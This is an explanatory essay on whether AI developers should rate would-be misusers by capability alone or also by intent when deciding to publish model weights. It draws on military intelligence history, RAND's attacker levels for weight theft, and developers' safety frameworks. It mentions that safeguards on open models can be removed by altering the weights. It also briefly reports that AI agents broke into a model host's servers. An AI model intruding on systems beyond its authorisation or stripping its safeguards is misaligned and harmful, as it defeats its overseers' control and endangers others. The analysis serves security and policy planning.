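# Rating attackers by capability and intent, or by capability alone, when deciding on AI model release

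## Threat ratings and the release of model weights

A threat rating is a judgement of how dangerous a particular person, group or state is to something that somebody wants to protect. Intelligence services rate foreign armies and terrorist groups, police forces rate stalkers, and companies rate thieves and hackers. AI developers now write threat ratings too. The most capable AI models can help a user break into computer networks, and may help with more harmful acts, so a company about to release one has to consider who would misuse it.

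Intelligence and counterterrorism agencies usually rate adversaries by capability and intent. Most AI security and release policies describe attackers only by their skill, money, staff and time. Whether they should also consider intent depends a good deal on the purpose of the rating and on what a company gives up when it releases a model.

### Threat, risk and their parts

Security specialists define a *threat actor* as a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. *Capability* is what the actor is able to do, given its skill, staff, money, equipment and time. *Intent* is what it wants to do, including the kind and scale of harm it seeks, and what it is willing to risk. *Opportunity* is access to the target at a time when an attempt could work. A *threat* is an actor with some of all three.

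Suppose a landlady's lodger moved out after a quarrel and kept his key. The key gives him capability, the grudge gives him intent, and her two-week holiday in August gives him an opportunity. Next door lives a retired locksmith who could open any door in the street but has no wish to. The landlady knows both men, so she would consider the lodger the greater threat, even though a ranking by capability puts the locksmith first. Most security planners, however, have never met the people they are worried about.

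*Risk* is a wider notion than threat. The usual formula multiplies three things:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the chance that somebody tries in a given period, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose the landlady puts the chance that the lodger tries this year at 1 in 50, his chance of success at 1 in 2, and her likely loss at £4,000. Her expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × £4,000, or £40 a year. A better lock that cuts his chance of success to 1 in 10 reduces it to £8 a year.

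The chance of an attempt, the chance of success and the size of the loss are not independent. For example, a lodger who hears about the new lock is less likely to try to break in. Capability affects more than one factor, since a more skilful burglar is more likely to get in and, if he can open the safe, to take more. Intent mainly affects the chance of an attempt, but it also affects the loss, because a man who wants to burn the house down would do more damage than one who wants the television. An AI model adds to capability, so it can raise the chance of success and the size of the loss even if nobody's intent changes. It may also tempt a few people who would otherwise never have tried.

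### What a rating is for

People ask for threat ratings when deciding how strongly to defend something, whom to watch, or whether to hand out a capability.

AI companies guarding a model's files against theft make the same kind of decision as a landlady choosing a new lock. The lock has to hold against anyone who comes to the door, including people she has never heard of, so she can ignore motives and consider only how skilled a burglar she wants to keep out. If she buys a stronger lock than she needs, she wastes some money.

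A police force can't choose whom to watch by skill alone. Its list would start with locksmiths, microbiologists and network engineers, nearly all of them harmless, and it would run out of officers long before it reached most of the people who meant harm.

Handing out a capability is more like lending a spare key. A landlady can lend hers to the locksmith and refuse the lodger based on their intent, because she knows them and can ask for the key back. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can do this less reliably, by checking who its customers are and closing their accounts. A company that publishes the model's weights for download can't choose who gets them or take them back.

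### Open weights

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model gives good answers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers send in questions and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. Open weights are different from open source. Many developers who describe a model as open withhold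 the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can't rebuild it from scratch, but they can still change what it does, which is what matters for misuse.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, because people copy the file and pass it on. Özcan and colleagues write that such models have "no undo button". Licence terms are a poor substitute for recall. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese users used the models for military purposes.

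A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor copies run elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported those accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so because the models run on a system it oversees. The developer of an open model can monitor customers of its own hosted version, but a careful criminal has no reason to use that version.

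The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users can often easily reverse the training that makes an open model decline harmful requests. Because developers also cannot recall an open model or monitor its use, AISI calls the risk of misuse from a dangerous one persistent and irreversible.

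Honest users benefit from the same features of open weights. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anybody, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it for years, because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to weights. Open models can help defenders too. In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open models to help investigate, because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models had wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack. That July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that the risks are real but argued that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers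 have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the skill and the starting date used to measure the gap.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had lagged by four months on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was around three months. Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On that index, the leading open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

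The gap in Raschka's figures also depends heavily on when it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day, as it will until someone releases a better open model. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, so these gaps show no smooth trend to project forward.

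Open models lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, and also ran them in simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February. It got as far in the long attack as a closed Anthropic model from the previous November. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated networks, which are few and have no live defenders.

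CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

By October Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This gap is wider than AISI's, partly because Epoch AI counted back from October, while AISI counted back from each open model's release date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. The leading closed models had since reached 171.

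AISI had described the arrival of the two April models as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, and in July it declined to predict whether open models would make the same jump. On Epoch AI's index, an open model had nearly done so within about half a year, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

Measuring a lag in months can also make the difference in performance sound larger than it is. The evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a story in WIRED, a closed OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.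 An attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and between 17 and 46 dollars with the OpenAI model.

There are two reasons to think the true gap is longer than these figures and one to think it is shorter. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they sell anything. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, which would fit with some developers training towards the public ones. The gap may be shorter because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underrated them. AISI also tested only cyber skills and warns against applying its result to other fields, so there is no comparable figure for biology, where the worst imaginable misuse lies.

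### Uplift and marginal risk

*Uplift* is how much a model adds to what an actor could do without it. The same model gives some actors more uplift than others. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. This probably saves a state hacking unit with its own specialists some time and money, while a small gang without such specialists gains an ability it did not have before.

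*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds, across the whole world, to what existing models and tools already make possible. It can be small even when uplift, which concerns a single actor, is large. For example, a new open model could offer large uplift over a search engine but almost no marginal risk if an equally able open model had come out a month earlier.

OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company first trained a version of the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

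Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI was measuring risk against a moving baseline. The objection is serious because small increases compound. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, a company could fairly call every increase insubstantial, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

Marginal risk also depends on what counts as already available. The fair baseline is a closed model as a misuser can use it, with its developer screening requests and banning accounts. That gives a criminal much less than a private copy of equal ability with the safeguards removed. Counting closed models without regard to these safeguards seems to understate the risk. Nearly every open release has a closed equivalent that has been on sale for months, so marginal risk would be close to zero almost by definition. AISI reasons in a similar way when it treats the lag between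 closed and open models as preparation time, a few months in which defenders can work with the strongest closed systems before similar abilities may be available without the same safeguards.

Estimating the marginal risk of releasing model weights requires a judgement about the people who would download them, and there are three main ways to make it. The simplest is to rank attackers by capability alone, as the research organisation RAND does with its five operational capacity levels. A developer using this approach would guard against a highly skilled attacker even if that attacker had no apparent motive. The second is to rate capability and intent separately and combine them in a table or score, which can put a less skilled attacker with a motive above a more skilled one without. The third is to estimate directly how probable a given kind of attack is with and without the release. Such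 estimates would draw on how often similar attacks have happened, but there are very few past cases of the attacks that most worry AI developers.

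## The argument for planning against capabilities, not intentions

People who rate attackers by capability alone are following a rule that soldiers worked out between the two world wars, which was to plan against what the enemy can do, whatever he seems to want. The soldiers reasoned that a commander's intentions are private and can change in a day, while his forces are visible and take years to build. They also thought it was worse to underrate an enemy than to overrate him, because underrating him could lose the war and overrating him would waste some effort.

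### Guessing and listing

The French colonel Jean-Charles Augustin Bernis made this case in an essay on military intelligence that compared two ways of advising a commander. An officer who uses the method of intentions tries to work out which manoeuvre the enemy has chosen, which Bernis's translator described as guessing, and the commander prepares for that one. An officer who uses the method of capabilities lists every manoeuvre the enemy could carry out that would affect the commander's plan. He then sorts them into a few groups by how they would affect the plan, and the commander takes each group into account.

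One of Bernis's main examples is the battle of Guise in August 1914, when the German Second Army was chasing the French Fifth Army across the river Oise. Within 24 hours, the German commander, von Bülow, decided first to wait for help from a neighbouring army, then to stretch his line to the right, then to cross the river, and finally, after a report from a single airman, to push forward everywhere. The French commander, Lanrezac, planned to retreat, then received orders to attack, first to the north and then to the north-west. Intelligence about either man's intention would have been out of date within the day. All of von Bülow's plans assumed that the French would go on retreating, so he was unprepared when they turned and fought.

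Sometimes the enemy may have no intention to discover. In 1870 the Germans planned a manoeuvre on the assumption that the French marshal Bazaine meant to retreat to Verdun, and historians still doubt whether he meant to do anything in particular. Bernis also thought that guessing at intentions encourages wishful thinking, since an anxious commander easily convinces himself that the enemy intends whatever would suit his own plan. His standard for a sound plan deliberately guarded against error in only one direction, requiring the commander to be certain that he had not exaggerated his own strength or underestimated the enemy's.

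Bernis favoured planning against capabilities and chose historical examples that supported his case. He treats the French defence of 15 July 1918 as a model of the method. French officers worked out what the Germans could do and had artillery ready to shell the assault troops as they gathered, which broke the attack almost before it began. But the French also relied on knowledge of German intentions. They knew when to fire because prisoners captured in a raid the evening before had revealed the hour of the attack.

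Major Edwin Schwien brought the same ideas to American readers in his 1936 book *Combat Intelligence*. According to Bigelow, a US Army historian, Schwien had graduated from the French war college and was teaching at the army's staff school at Fort Leavenworth. He probably learned the distinction in France. In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on how intelligence agencies assess threats, Vandepeer (2011) notes that Schwien used von Bülow's German Second Army in 1914 to discuss capabilities and intentions.

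The rule then passed from soldiers to civilians. When the United States created the CIA in 1947, the agency had no doctrine of its own and borrowed heavily from military intelligence, as Smith recalled in *Notes on "Capabilities" in National Intelligence*. A reply to Smith, *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, points out that under military doctrine the intelligence officer should give his commander a list of enemy capabilities and, where he has evidence for it, the relative probability that the enemy will use each one. The doctrine therefore allowed judgements of likelihood, but the full list came first so that a guess about the enemy's plans could not remove anything from it.

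### NSC 68

Bernis's enemy had already declared war, so the only question about his intentions was which road he would take. In peacetime, the question is whether the other side means to attack at all. Governments applied the battlefield rule to this broader question during the Cold War. The best-known example is a paper that Paul Nitze, a State Department official, and a small group of colleagues wrote for President Truman in April 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August and communists had taken control of mainland China.

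In *NSC 68*, Nitze's group listed what the Soviet Union could do if war broke out in 1950: overrun most of Western Europe, bomb Britain, and attack selected targets in North America with atomic weapons. The group also cited a CIA estimate that the Soviet stockpile would grow from 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 to 200 in mid-1954. About half of the bombs sent might reach their targets, so 200 bombs meant about 100 explosions, enough to damage the United States seriously. The group therefore considered the date when the stockpile would reach 200 critical.

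The argument for acting at once rested on how long it takes to build an army. *NSC 68* estimated that the United States would need two to three years to increase its forces significantly in peacetime, so to be ready by mid-1954 it would have to begin by mid-1952 at the latest, whatever anyone then believed about Stalin's plans. The report repeated a 1948 judgement that Soviet leaders probably did not intend to attack, but added that nobody could rule out an attack. A planner who relied on that judgement of Soviet intentions might have delayed the build-up.

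Vandepeer cites a comparison that seems to support planning against capabilities. The historian Matthew Perl compared *NSC 68* with British assessments of the same period and found that the two countries agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Americans inferred what Moscow wanted from communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to what Moscow had done. Some of the agreement may mean little, since the two countries shared sources and sometimes whole reports and could have made the same mistakes. But they disagreed about intentions despite this sharing, which suggests that intentions were harder to judge.

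But Nitze's group did not follow the capabilities rule strictly. Its chapter on the Soviet Union opens with "the Kremlin's design for world domination", which is a claim about intent, and much of the urgency in what follows depends on it. The group was also arguing for more defence spending, while the Secretary of Defense had committed himself to a budget of no more than $13.5 billion, according to *NSC-68*, a collection of the original documents (Nitze and Drew, 1994). Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, later wrote that he had wanted the paper to bludgeon top officials into a decision, though Nitze disagreed that it was as much advocacy as strategy. After the Korean War broke out in June, Truman endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion. A rule that excuses overestimates appeals to people who want more money for defence, which is a reason to check their figures carefully.

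### Planning without a named enemy

After the Cold War, the Pentagon sized its forces to fight two regional wars at once, usually imagined as wars with Iraq and North Korea. The Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, a report Congress requires every four years, replaced this with what it called capabilities-based planning. Planners would now focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the war would happen. They could not know which government or group would threaten the United States in twenty years, but they could predict that it would use surprise, deception and missiles.

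This goes further than Bernis, who knew whose army he was facing. He could finish his list because a particular army in a particular place can only do so many things. An unnamed enemy could do almost anything, so planners have to decide which enemies are plausible, and they can hardly do that without some view of what those enemies want. The 2001 review itself warned that a military competitor with formidable resources might emerge in Asia. It didn't name a country, but most readers probably took it to mean China.

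Cryptographers have a parallel rule, and it has held up better. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon told designers more bluntly to assume that the enemy knows the system. Designers can't tell what a defector or a captured machine has revealed. An army can also change its keys overnight, but replacing all its cipher machines takes far longer.

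The rule works so well in cryptography mainly because overestimating the enemy adds so little burden. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and the honest user barely notices. Armies have to spend far more to prepare for a stronger enemy. Protecting an AI model's files falls somewhere in between, since strong security costs money and slows down the staff.

### How capability estimates go wrong

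The capabilities rule assumes that planners can see what the other side has. American intelligence got this badly wrong twice in the 1950s.

By the usual account, the Soviet air force flew the same few heavy bombers past the crowd more than once at a Moscow air show in 1955, and American observers counted them each time. The next year, American estimators projected that the Soviet Union could have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200 by then. People called the imagined American shortfall the "bomber gap".

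The "missile gap" followed. In 1958 estimators judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, estimators put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25, at most a twentieth of the earlier figure.

Both mistakes had a similar cause. Estimates of how many bombers or missiles Soviet factories could build were then treated as forecasts of how many they would build. But how much of its factory capacity a government uses depends on its intent. Khrushchev, for example, chose not to build many of his first, clumsy long-range missiles and waited for better ones. Planners may be able to count a rival's current weapons without guessing at its intent, but they can't forecast what it will have in four years that way, and they need the forecast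 if their own forces take two or three years to build.

In the rule's defence, analysts could check these errors. American spy planes photographed Soviet airfields from 1956 and satellites followed in 1960, so the argument about numbers ended within a few years, but no photograph could have shown what Khrushchev wanted. American analysts also made the opposite mistake. Embarrassed by the missile gap, they spent much of the 1960s predicting fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to deploy.

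Small groups are harder to watch than states. Vandepeer mainly complains that agencies developed their methods for clearly defined states and then applied them, almost unchanged, to terrorists. In July 2005 four British men attacked London's transport system with home-made bombs, and 56 people died. Satellites could not have photographed that capability, and it did not take years to build. Preparation can be even shorter with an open-weight model, because an attacker gains whatever the model adds as soon as he has downloaded it and has a computer that can run it. In that case, the belief that capabilities change slowly and intentions quickly may be backwards.

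### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let panels of outside experts read the agency's secret material on Soviet forces and write rival estimates. The outsiders became known as Team B. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and included Nitze.

Team B, the panel led by Pipes, accused the CIA of counting hardware and neglecting what Soviet leaders wanted, although people often cite the panel as an example of what happens when planners consider only capabilities. It then assumed the worst about Soviet intentions, which influenced how it interpreted the hardware. For example, it found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might already have done so in secret. It also expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984,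 more than twice the true number.

The reasoning about submarines is the more worrying of the two mistakes. If missing evidence counts as a sign of concealment, no observation can lower the estimate. Bernis would have objected, because he wanted officers to base their list of what the enemy could do on what they had found out. "Imagination should be inexorably excluded from interpretation," he wrote. Worst-case reasoning produces a long list without that evidence. Anyone who writes capability tiers for AI attackers can make the same mistake by crediting a gang with every skill that nobody has shown it to lack.

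### When a defence looks like an attack

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives another reason to doubt that overrating an enemy merely wastes money. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the *security dilemma*. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid German trade and seize German colonies, whether or not Britain meant them to. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right about the German fleet but failed to see how their own fleet threatened Germany.

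If both sides plan against capabilities, each side's precautions add to the threats the other must plan for. Nitze's group came close to admitting this. It rejected a promise not to use atomic weapons first, partly because it expected the Kremlin to follow the same rule and give American capabilities far more weight than American declarations. It also accepted that American rearmament might lead the Kremlin to start a war, but judged this a smaller risk than staying weak. It may have been right, but if rearmament can provoke a war, overrating an enemy can make an attack more likely as well as cost money.

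Jervis also describes how worst-case planners overlook the peaceful option. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared three cases for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds one alone, Russia builds one alone, or both build. In that comparison, Britain did better by building. The memorandum left out the case in which neither country built, which would have cost nothing.

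The security dilemma is much weaker when a defence can't also be used as a weapon. Jervis gives the example of a householder who puts bars on his windows, which should alarm only burglars. Similarly, an AI company threatens nobody when it guards a model's files against theft or declines to publish them. Its caution burdens the company and the honest users who would have run the model.

Jervis also offers a rough test of when a planner can safely consider intentions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal his intentions before responding, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then. How far a planner can rely on intentions thus depends much more on how much he would lose by waiting to see them than on how well he can guess them.

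### Well-armed friends

The hardest objection to the doctrine is that nobody follows it. France and Britain could destroy American cities, but the Pentagon does not plan against them. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Governments sometimes refer to intent openly. Vandepeer quotes the British national security strategy of 2009, in which the government foresaw no state "with the intent and capability" to threaten the independence of the UK mainland. Several states had the capability, so the judgment depended on intent.

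The case for a defence depends partly on the attacker's intent, because intent affects the chance of an attack. Suppose a defence costs C a year and would prevent a loss of L if an attack came. It is worth its cost only if p × L is greater than C, where p is the yearly chance of an attack. If L is 1,000 and C is 10, p has to be above 1%. The claim that underrating an enemy is worse than overrating him amounts to the claim that L is much larger than C, which lowers the threshold for p but doesn't remove it. Planners leave France off the list because their beliefs about what the French want lead them to think p is close to zero.

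The best reply is that judging whether a country is a friend differs from the guessing Bernis mocked. Von Bülow's plan could change in an hour, but whether France is a friend depends on treaties, shared bases and decades of conduct, which change slowly and in public view. Planners can therefore use intent to decide which countries to defend against, and capability to decide how strongly. This is sensible provided that friendships last longer than it takes to build a defence.

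That condition is less reassuring than it sounds. Jervis points out that leaders change their minds or lose power, and no government can bind its successors. Nitze recalled that when the Second World War ended, most American opinion favoured working with Stalin, and only a minority thought the Soviet Union would be the main problem. Less than five years later he was writing *NSC 68*. Rebuilding American forces would take two or three years, so the United States had time to change its mind about an ally and still rearm, but with little to spare.

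A developer about to publish a model's weights would find this division hard to copy, because it can't sort the people who download the model into friends and enemies. If it goes by capability alone, it has to withhold any model that could help somebody do serious damage. To release any of these models, it needs some idea of how many downloaders would want to use them that way, which is the p that the capabilities rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

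## Attacker tiers in AI security and safety policies

Few people who write AI security rules try to estimate p. Most rank attackers by their resources and work out what a defence or test must handle at each rank. These ranks are called *capability tiers*, an idea that came to AI from computer security.

### From six tiers to five levels

An early ranking of hackers appeared in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The Board concluded that American forces could not rely on their computer networks against the most sophisticated opponents, and it sorted possible attackers into six tiers. Roughly, attackers in the lowest tiers use software flaws that other people have already found, those in the middle find new ones, and those in the top two can create flaws in systems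 that look well protected. According to Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013), creating such flaws takes billions of dollars and many years, and only a few countries could do it, including the United States, China and Russia. Placing the United States in the top tiers makes sense only if the ranking ignores motive.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to rank attackers and then analyse its risks against that ranking, according to Lawfare's *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats*.

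RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how companies can prevent theft of a model's weights, defines five *operational capacity* (OC) levels for attackers. Its researchers recognized that attackers' money, skill, numbers and equipment can vary separately, but combined them into one scale, on which attackers at each level can do whatever those at lower levels can.

| Level | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position |
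|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking equipment |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or inside access |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
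| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The budgets are upper limits that rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100, so OC3 covers everything from a gang with $20,000 to one with $1 million. RAND also puts criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees in OC3 because a company has to spend about the same to keep any of them out. That is a good reason to group them when planning security, but they want very different things, and that might matter a good deal to a company deciding whether to publish a model.

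RAND rates operations rather than the people behind them. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of strangers counts as OC1, and a capable group on a low-priority job counts as OC2. The strongest states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but they save OC5 for the few targets they care about most. Part of the difference between OC4 and OC5 is therefore how badly a government wants something. A company that protects its weights against OC4 but not OC5 is assuming that no great power wants them that much, which is a judgement about intent even if nobody at the company has thought of it that way.

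### How the levels set security requirements

To turn attacker levels into security requirements, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each OC level, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the OC level with the same number. A defence against a method is first required at the lowest security level whose attackers score more than 1 on it. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals doesn't need to defend against those eight.

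Each level adds to the requirements of the one before. At SL1 a company mostly needs ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates. At SL2 it keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops. At SL3 it lets staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and has two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight, with the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

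The scores are more reliable for weak attackers than for strong ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed widely about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also warns that the public record leaves out most advanced attacks, since states hide them well.

Intent affects the scores too. RAND defined feasibility as the chance that a single operation using a given method would succeed, and told the experts to consider whether the attacker would be willing to carry it out, given the cost and risk. A low score for an armed break-in could therefore mean either that a group lacks guns or that it is unwilling to risk being shot.

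RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) has since applied the same five OC levels to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI models, some of which a person could memorise in a short conversation. The researchers consulted 20 experts, listed 44 attack methods, and set five matching levels of protection. The experts thought even OC1 attackers could use several of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or tricking employees, because these depend on the defender's carelessness. Ranking attackers by capability therefore doesn't help much with these methods. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND's design for data centres that run trained models, also uses SL5 as its target.

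Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let the company decide which attackers to defend against. They describe what it would need to do to protect a given secret against a given level of attacker. They say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. This is sensible advice, but a company can follow it only by judging what thieves want.

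The scheme does not cover published weights. RAND notes that once a model is public, guarding particular copies achieves nothing. It recommends deciding whether to publish a model based on whether its risks justify controlling access. The OC levels were not meant for that decision, which companies address in a separate document.

### How developers describe the attacker

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most consist of promises to tighten security, restrict access or withhold the model if it could give a certain kind of person serious help with a certain kind of harm.

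Uplift varies so much from one person to another that a release decision can depend on how a company describes the attacker. A company that pictured a professional virologist could release a model that a company picturing a biology student would hold back.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected these descriptions from the twelve developers that had published frameworks by 21 April 2026. He covered misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic's was less than three weeks old when he read it), so some wording may have changed.

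Many of the companies classify attackers by education. For weapons, Anthropic describes people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and for novel weapons, expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Microsoft's descriptions range from people with a science or engineering education to experts with PhDs. G42, an Emirati company, describes someone with only introductory biology, and Amazon describes a hacker with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Other companies classify attackers by resources. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and well-resourced states for hacking.

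Magic, a small company that builds coding models, gives the fullest description of an attacker. This attacker has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, spends three months and $1 million on computing, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of misuse, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for hacking.

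Zhang's main complaint is that phrases such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" are usually undefined, so outsiders can't check whether a company's tests fit the attacker it claims to worry about. One of his examples is the number of attempts a model gets at a task. If it succeeds 3% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 14% in five attempts and about 95% in a hundred. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker's time and money and on whether he can recognise a success, none of which "well-resourced" specifies.

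Companies already base important conclusions on such phrases. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. It argues that the people a model would help most with weapons, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to match the ability of RAND's OC3 groups to steal one. This is a good argument for spending less on guarding a closed model. It doesn't apply to an open model, because the developer gives the weights to everyone, including people who couldn't have stolen them.

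The developers that describe attackers in the most detail mostly keep their models closed. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely said nothing in public about the attackers they have in mind.

### Six ratings instead of one

Zhang proposes that developers use a standard form to rate the attacker on six attributes. Four have named tiers described in words, while money and time have numerical limits. RAND's single scale assumes that money, staff and skill rise together, which isn't true of an extremist with a doctorate and no money.

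| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Types requests into existing products; runs a model independently; builds tools around models; alters the weights; does what nobody has done before |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; can carry it out and fix problems alone; has intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster; 4–12 people with an informal leader; 12–30 with set roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
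| Operational infrastructure | What the public can get; restricted facilities that someone else controls; the attacker's own facilities; large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; $1,000–$50,000; $50,000–$1 million; $1–10 million; over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months |

Zhang based the attributes partly on RAND's levels and the tiers on several other sources. The ladder of AI skill adapts a standard that security firms use to share information about hackers. The organisational tiers draw on a study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation between 1970 and 2007.

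A developer that rates each attacker only by their own AI skill will underestimate who can misuse an open model. Altering a model's weights to remove its safeguards takes fourth-tier AI skill, but someone with that skill can post the altered copy online, where a person in a much lower tier can download it.

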